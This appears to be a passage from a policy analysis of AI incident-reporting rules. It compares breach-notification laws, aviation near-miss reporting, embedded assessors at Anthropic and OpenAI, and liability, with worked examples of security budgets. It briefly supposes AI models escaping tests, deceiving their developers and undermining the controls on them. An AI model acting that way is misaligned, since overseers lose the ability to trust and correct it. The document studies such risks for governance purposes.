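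Government customers also influence what AI developers protect. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Such a customer cares whether a foreign state can steal the model it relies on, but the security rules for federal suppliers, like breach laws, focus on the customer's own data.

Competition probably matters more than any of these, and it can weaken protection of every kind. A month without changes to training tasks, or several weeks without outside tests, gives rivals time to catch up. In August, Anthropic called for a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down. A developer under this pressure will cut back first on precautions that delay its next model, such as checking test environments, and last on those that customers ask about before they sign. The result would look much like a skew caused by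 breach notification laws. Telling the two causes apart would require security staffing figures from developers that hold a lot of personal data and from those that hold little, and companies do not publish them.

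## Ways to reduce the skew in AI reporting rules

AI developers may neglect weight security and testing for reasons unrelated to breach notification laws, such as the race to release the next model. A reform that makes outsiders safer is therefore more valuable than one that only evens out reporting duties. Some proposals change which harms developers must report or who reads the reports, while others give developers a separate reason to prevent harm.

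### Widening the trigger

US state laws mostly don't require a developer to report anything until someone gets hurt. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose that three kinds of event should trigger an international response immediately, even if nobody has yet been harmed. These are a deployed model helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of a model. They argue that early reports make sense when there is little time to act, when severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and when no single party can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer whose weights are stolen usually cannot see what the thief does with them.

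Their precedent is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza that infects people. Gomez and colleagues also ran ten AI incidents through an eight-part test that includes their early trigger. Five qualified for an international response, two qualified for a lesser alert, and three were discarded. None of the ten was a theft of model weights, and the researchers applied the test themselves, so the exercise checks how clear the criteria are but not whether early reports prevent harm.

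The two-asset example shows how a wider trigger might change spending. Let A be customer data and B be model weights. The firm has a fixed budget of $6 million and must report breaches of A, which adds $80 million to the cost of each one. If a new law adds a penalty of P million dollars to each theft of B, the firm's expected loss on B before any spending is (64 + P)/4 million dollars. The firm spends a million dollars on A and b million on B, choosing them so that 36/(1 + a)² equals (64 + P)/(4(1 + b)²). The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

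| Penalty for a theft of B | Spending on A | Spending on B | Breach probability, A | Breach probability, B | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.2% | 7.8% | 42.5 |
| 80, but only a quarter of thefts come to light | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5.5% | 7.2% | 40.4 |
| 80 | 3 | 3 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 37.3 |
| 512 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 9.4% | 4.7% | 34.1 |

An equal penalty restores the original even split. Society saves about $5 million a year, but customers are less safe, because the chance of a breach of A rises from 5.2% to 6.25%. The best penalty for B is $512 million. It makes a theft of B cost the firm four times as much as a breach of A, the same ratio as society's losses.

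Real thefts of weights may be closer to the case in which only a quarter are discovered, since a spy has good reason to hide the theft. In that case, the penalty restores only about a third of the money that the duty to report A had diverted from B. A firm that fears the penalty also has less reason to look for thefts.

A wider trigger still leaves some assets uncovered. Suppose the firm has a total budget of $9 million and a third asset, C, such as its unpublished training methods, with the same costs and risks as the others. With no duty to report, each asset has a 6.25% probability of breach. C's probability rises to 7.3% if the firm must report breaches of A, and to 8.3% if it must report breaches of both A and B. Adding weights to the list of reportable assets would make training methods less safe, unless the same controls protected both.

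Dangerous capabilities raise a different problem, because a developer finds them only if it tests for them. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous capability, and finding it early saves the developer $8 million. The test is worth running because it saves $1.6 million on average. If the developer must report what it finds, and the report costs it $10 million in delays and bad publicity, each discovery leaves it $2 million worse off, so it would rather not test even if testing were free. METR raised this objection to its own ideas about disclosure, according to Pulse Augur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, an AI-written summary.

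Legislators would also have to say which capabilities count. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that even President Biden's executive order on AI, while it was in force, never required companies to run particular tests or report particular capabilities. It recommends setting the reporting threshold below the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, to give the government time to react. But a low threshold produces more reports. Gomez and colleagues warn that a trigger becomes meaningless if it is always met, and suggest that for continuing harms the trigger should be an abnormal change in their rate. They also want authorities to combine incidents with a common cause, as EU rules already require banks to do when their computer systems fail. This would cover a model that did moderate damage to each of 40 companies.

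### Near misses and aviation's confidential reports

Near misses are much more common than disasters, so reporting them could reveal a trend early, as the lower tiers of API 754 can inside an oil company. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding duty to report near misses in the instruments it reviewed. Under the EU Code, a near miss reaches the AI Office most quickly through an update to the developer's own safety documents, and the developer decides whether the event is serious enough to need one. South Korea's guidance for financial firms is stricter because it requires a report when there is concern that an incident may happen.

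The usual model for a near-miss system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set one up, and NASA took it over in 1976 because pilots did not want to report their mistakes to the agency that could ground them.

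Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report safety problems to NASA. Analysts read each report, call the reporter if they need to know more, and remove identifying details. They warn the FAA or the industry about urgent hazards and add the report to a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, and it normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. People therefore have something to gain by reporting, whereas a firm that reports a data breach mostly loses.

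It is much less clear how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but the FAA also began around then to require airliners to carry a device that warns pilots of approaching ground, and aircraft, training and traffic control have all improved. NASA itself cautions that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is. They do describe how things go wrong, sometimes before anyone has died.

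European aviation shows that a legal duty to report can coexist with protection for those who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes an EU regulation that combines compulsory and voluntary reports, requires authorities to remove identifying details, and protects people who report honest mistakes. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to reform the EU AI Act along these lines by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators. India's AI governance guidelines propose a national incident database with no threat of penalties.

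Such a system could work less well for AI for two reasons. There are thousands of airline pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, so a report that a frontier model had escaped from a test in May might identify the company even without its name. ASRS also protects individuals, whereas reports about AI would normally come from the company. Letting employees report directly would be closer to ASRS, and might have brought the 2023 theft from OpenAI's staff forum to an authority's attention, since some staff thought it was serious.

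A reporting channel for staff would also pick up problems that software misses. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also note that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, and that definitions disagree about the line between a near miss and an incident. If each developer drew that line for itself, the reports would be as hard to compare as the leak counts at BP's refineries.

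### Telling an authority instead of the public

Confidential reporting reduces the harm firms suffer from disclosing a risk, while still requiring them to report it. It also has a security benefit for AI, because a public account of how thieves got in, or of which attacks a model can carry out, may help the next attacker. Confidentiality may also lead firms to report more. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that firms will report less if they fear exposing their intellectual property, and points to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a system for checking compliance.

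Evidence from other fields is less favourable to secrecy. The mine safety filings and Tomar's emissions study both suggest that publicity puts pressure on firms that a regulator's knowledge alone does not. An authority that received an AI developer's reports in confidence would have to supply that pressure itself, by demanding changes or restricting sales.

An AI authority might also look in the wrong places, as OSHA did when it used injury rates to choose which sites to inspect. If the authority has many reports of misbehaving chatbots and none of stolen model weights, it could easily repeat the skew in those reports in its own work.

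*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a further reason to publish. Companies do not yet make standard claims that outsiders could check about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra doubts that safety standards can develop if everyone has to rely on the private judgement of a few people. When firms report confidentially, the authority gets the facts, but other researchers cannot debate what those facts mean.

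Under METR ideas summarised by Pulse Augur, a developer could share its most sensitive findings only with government bodies, selected researchers or trusted intermediaries. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests writing several versions of each report, so that the public sees broad categories without narrative and investigators see the full detail. Because there are so few developers, though, California may have to keep its anonymous annual summaries vague to avoid identifying them.

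### The case against more reporting

Reports cost money to write and read, and most of them may achieve little. In *An Economic Analysis of Notification Requirements for Data Security Breaches*, Lenard estimated that telling consumers about a breach is worth only $7.50 to $10 per person affected. Of every hundred people whose data is stolen, perhaps two become victims of fraud. Most of those victims face false charges on existing credit accounts and bear very little of the loss. Even a good notice removes only 10% to 20% of the expected cost. Businesses bore $50 billion of the $55 billion annual cost of identity theft and related fraud, so Lenard argues that they already had strong reasons to protect data. Lenard recommends notifying only the customers most at risk.

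That argument is harder to make for AI. The estimate counts what people gain by protecting themselves after a warning, but nobody can write to the future victims of a stolen model. The value of a report on stolen weights depends on whether the authority can act on it, such as by warning hospitals or preparing defences against that model. Businesses also bear most of the losses from identity theft, but outsiders might bear most of the harm from an attack with a stolen model.

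Another objection is that penalties for disclosure depend partly on luck. Verstraete and Zarsky argue that some breaches will happen even to careful firms, so two firms with the same security can fare very differently. A developer that searches its records thoroughly may also look more dangerous than one that barely looks, which gives both a reason to search less.

Verstraete and Zarsky also distinguish a firm's precautions from its *activity level*, or how often it does the risky thing. Debates about breach laws mostly concern precautions, but a firm can also reduce its risk by storing less data. An AI developer that must report stolen weights may improve safety by keeping them on fewer machines, but one that must report every accident during testing may harm safety by running fewer tests.

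Sidhu and colleagues add that a broad reporting duty may overwhelm the authorities, particularly if staff have to review each report by hand. They also note that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself. Others they cite want developers to report every incident and near miss, because small harms can add up to a large one. Thefts of model weights are probably too rare to burden anyone, so the concern about overload applies mainly to near misses. It is also hard to know in advance which reports will be useful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls a reporting system a critical first step toward judging the costs and benefits of regulation, since regulators otherwise lack the data.

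### Duties to secure and to test

A government can also require firms to take the precautions. This reduces the skew more directly than publicity does, because a firm cannot meet a duty to protect B by moving money away from it. In the two-asset example with a budget of 6, requiring the firm to spend at least 4 on B leaves 2 for A and lowers the total cost to society to 34.3. That is almost as low as under the ideal penalty of $512 million, and the rule works even if no theft is ever discovered.

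The rule can backfire if it covers only one asset. If the government requires spending of 9 on weights (B), the ideal amount without a budget limit, and the firm raises its total budget only to 9, customer data (A) gets nothing. The total cost then rises to 44.0, which is worse than with no rule on weights. If the firm also keeps spending 3.8 on customer data, the cost falls to 28.0. A spending requirement should therefore cover all the serious risks, including those that already have reporting rules.

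Thaw's *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects* recommends this combination for data security, placing disclosure rules inside broader regulation. Thaw's earlier claim that combined rules work better rests on weak evidence from breach counts. Some laws let a firm stay silent if harm is unlikely, and Thaw also recommends that these laws presume the firm must notify. This recommendation has better support, because Bisogni and colleagues found that firms reported fewer breaches where the law left the judgement about harm to them. The same presumption could apply to a model that deceives its developer, so the developer would have to report the deception unless it could show that catastrophic risk had not increased.

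A duty to test would also deal with developers who would rather not know about a risk, because skipping the test would break the law. Drafting it would be difficult because precise requirements, which the evidence on nursing home citations supports, are easy to satisfy on paper, as happened with the trailer form at Texas City. A list of required tests may also draw staff away from dangers not yet on it. Tests for AI capabilities become outdated quickly, so a legislature would probably have to let an agency update the list.

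### Assessors inside the firm

An outside assessor working inside the company can find harms that the company did not look for or would prefer not to mention. An assessor with wide access could plausibly raise the chance of discovering a hidden breach past 47%, the point where reporting became cheaper than hiding in the earlier example. The closest precedent is the federal mine inspector, who does not depend on the mine's owner to find violations.

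Anthropic announced such an arrangement in October 2026. Six METR staff work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants evaluators to see this evidence and report their conclusions because some evidence about safety would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training.

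This is more freedom than METR had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a report from August using only that document. Anthropic had the right to block the review's publication, but it removed nothing.

The wider access has come with more redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research, states its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR lists the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know that something is missing but cannot judge it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the danger from AI agents inside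 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The reports cover different subjects, but assessors who see more secrets will probably have more to leave out.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently.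 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the team may say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week agreement starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce takes no payment. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce may publish results only on released models, so outsiders will learn nothing from this pilot about the models that developers use before launch. Those models may also escape the EU's reporting rules.

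That gap matters because some harms happen well before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that assessors can talk freely only to pre-approved staff and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

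Nursing homes add staff for their inspections, and a six-week visit with a known start date could prompt AI developers to do something similar. A permanent team with access to old records would be much harder to prepare for. Both companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily and could end them, and a developer with more to hide doesn't have to invite anyone. A law could make assessors compulsory and guarantee their right to publish, but lawmakers would still have to decide who chooses and pays them.

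### Liability and insurance

Courts could instead make a developer pay for the harm that outsiders suffer. This works unusually well in the two-asset example. Suppose the firm bears the full social losses, $100 million for a breach of A and $400 million for a theft of B, and faces no extra reporting penalty. It then spends $4 million on A and $9 million on B if its budget has no limit, or $1.7 million and $4.3 million if its budget is $6 million. In both cases this is the best possible choice for society, so a legislator would not need to know whether the firm's budget is fixed.

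In practice, developers would rarely have to pay for the full loss. If a theft cost society $10 billion but the developer could pay no more than $2 billion before going bankrupt, it would spend $21 million on protecting the weights instead of the ideal $49 million. Victims would also have to show that the attacker used that developer's model, which may be impossible if the thief ran it privately. If only one such case in ten succeeded, the developer would spend about $15 million, even with no limit on what it could pay.

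Compulsory insurance could solve part of the bankruptcy problem, because the insurer would be liable for damages that the developer could not pay. It would improve safety only if the insurer checked the developer's precautions and charged careless firms more. Insurers price car accident cover using millions of past claims, but they have none for catastrophes caused by stolen frontier models. An insurer might also cap its cover far below the possible damage, which would leave the bankruptcy problem unsolved in the worst cases.

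The standard of liability also matters. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts would have little basis for deciding what counts as reasonable care with a frontier model. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was, which also gives it a reason to do fewer dangerous things. Verstraete and Zarsky argue that breach notification fits neither model but helps both work, because people cannot sue over a harm they do not know about.

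Liability can in turn make firms report less. Lawyers for breached companies already discourage written reports that plaintiffs could use, and a developer facing billions of dollars in claims would have a much stronger reason to do the same. Aviation combines liability with confidential reporting. An airline can owe damages to the families of people who die in a crash, but the FAA does not use confidential reports about smaller mistakes in enforcement. An AI law could let victims sue over a stolen model but bar them from using the developer's near-miss reports as evidence, although this might make it harder for them to prove that the developer had been careless.
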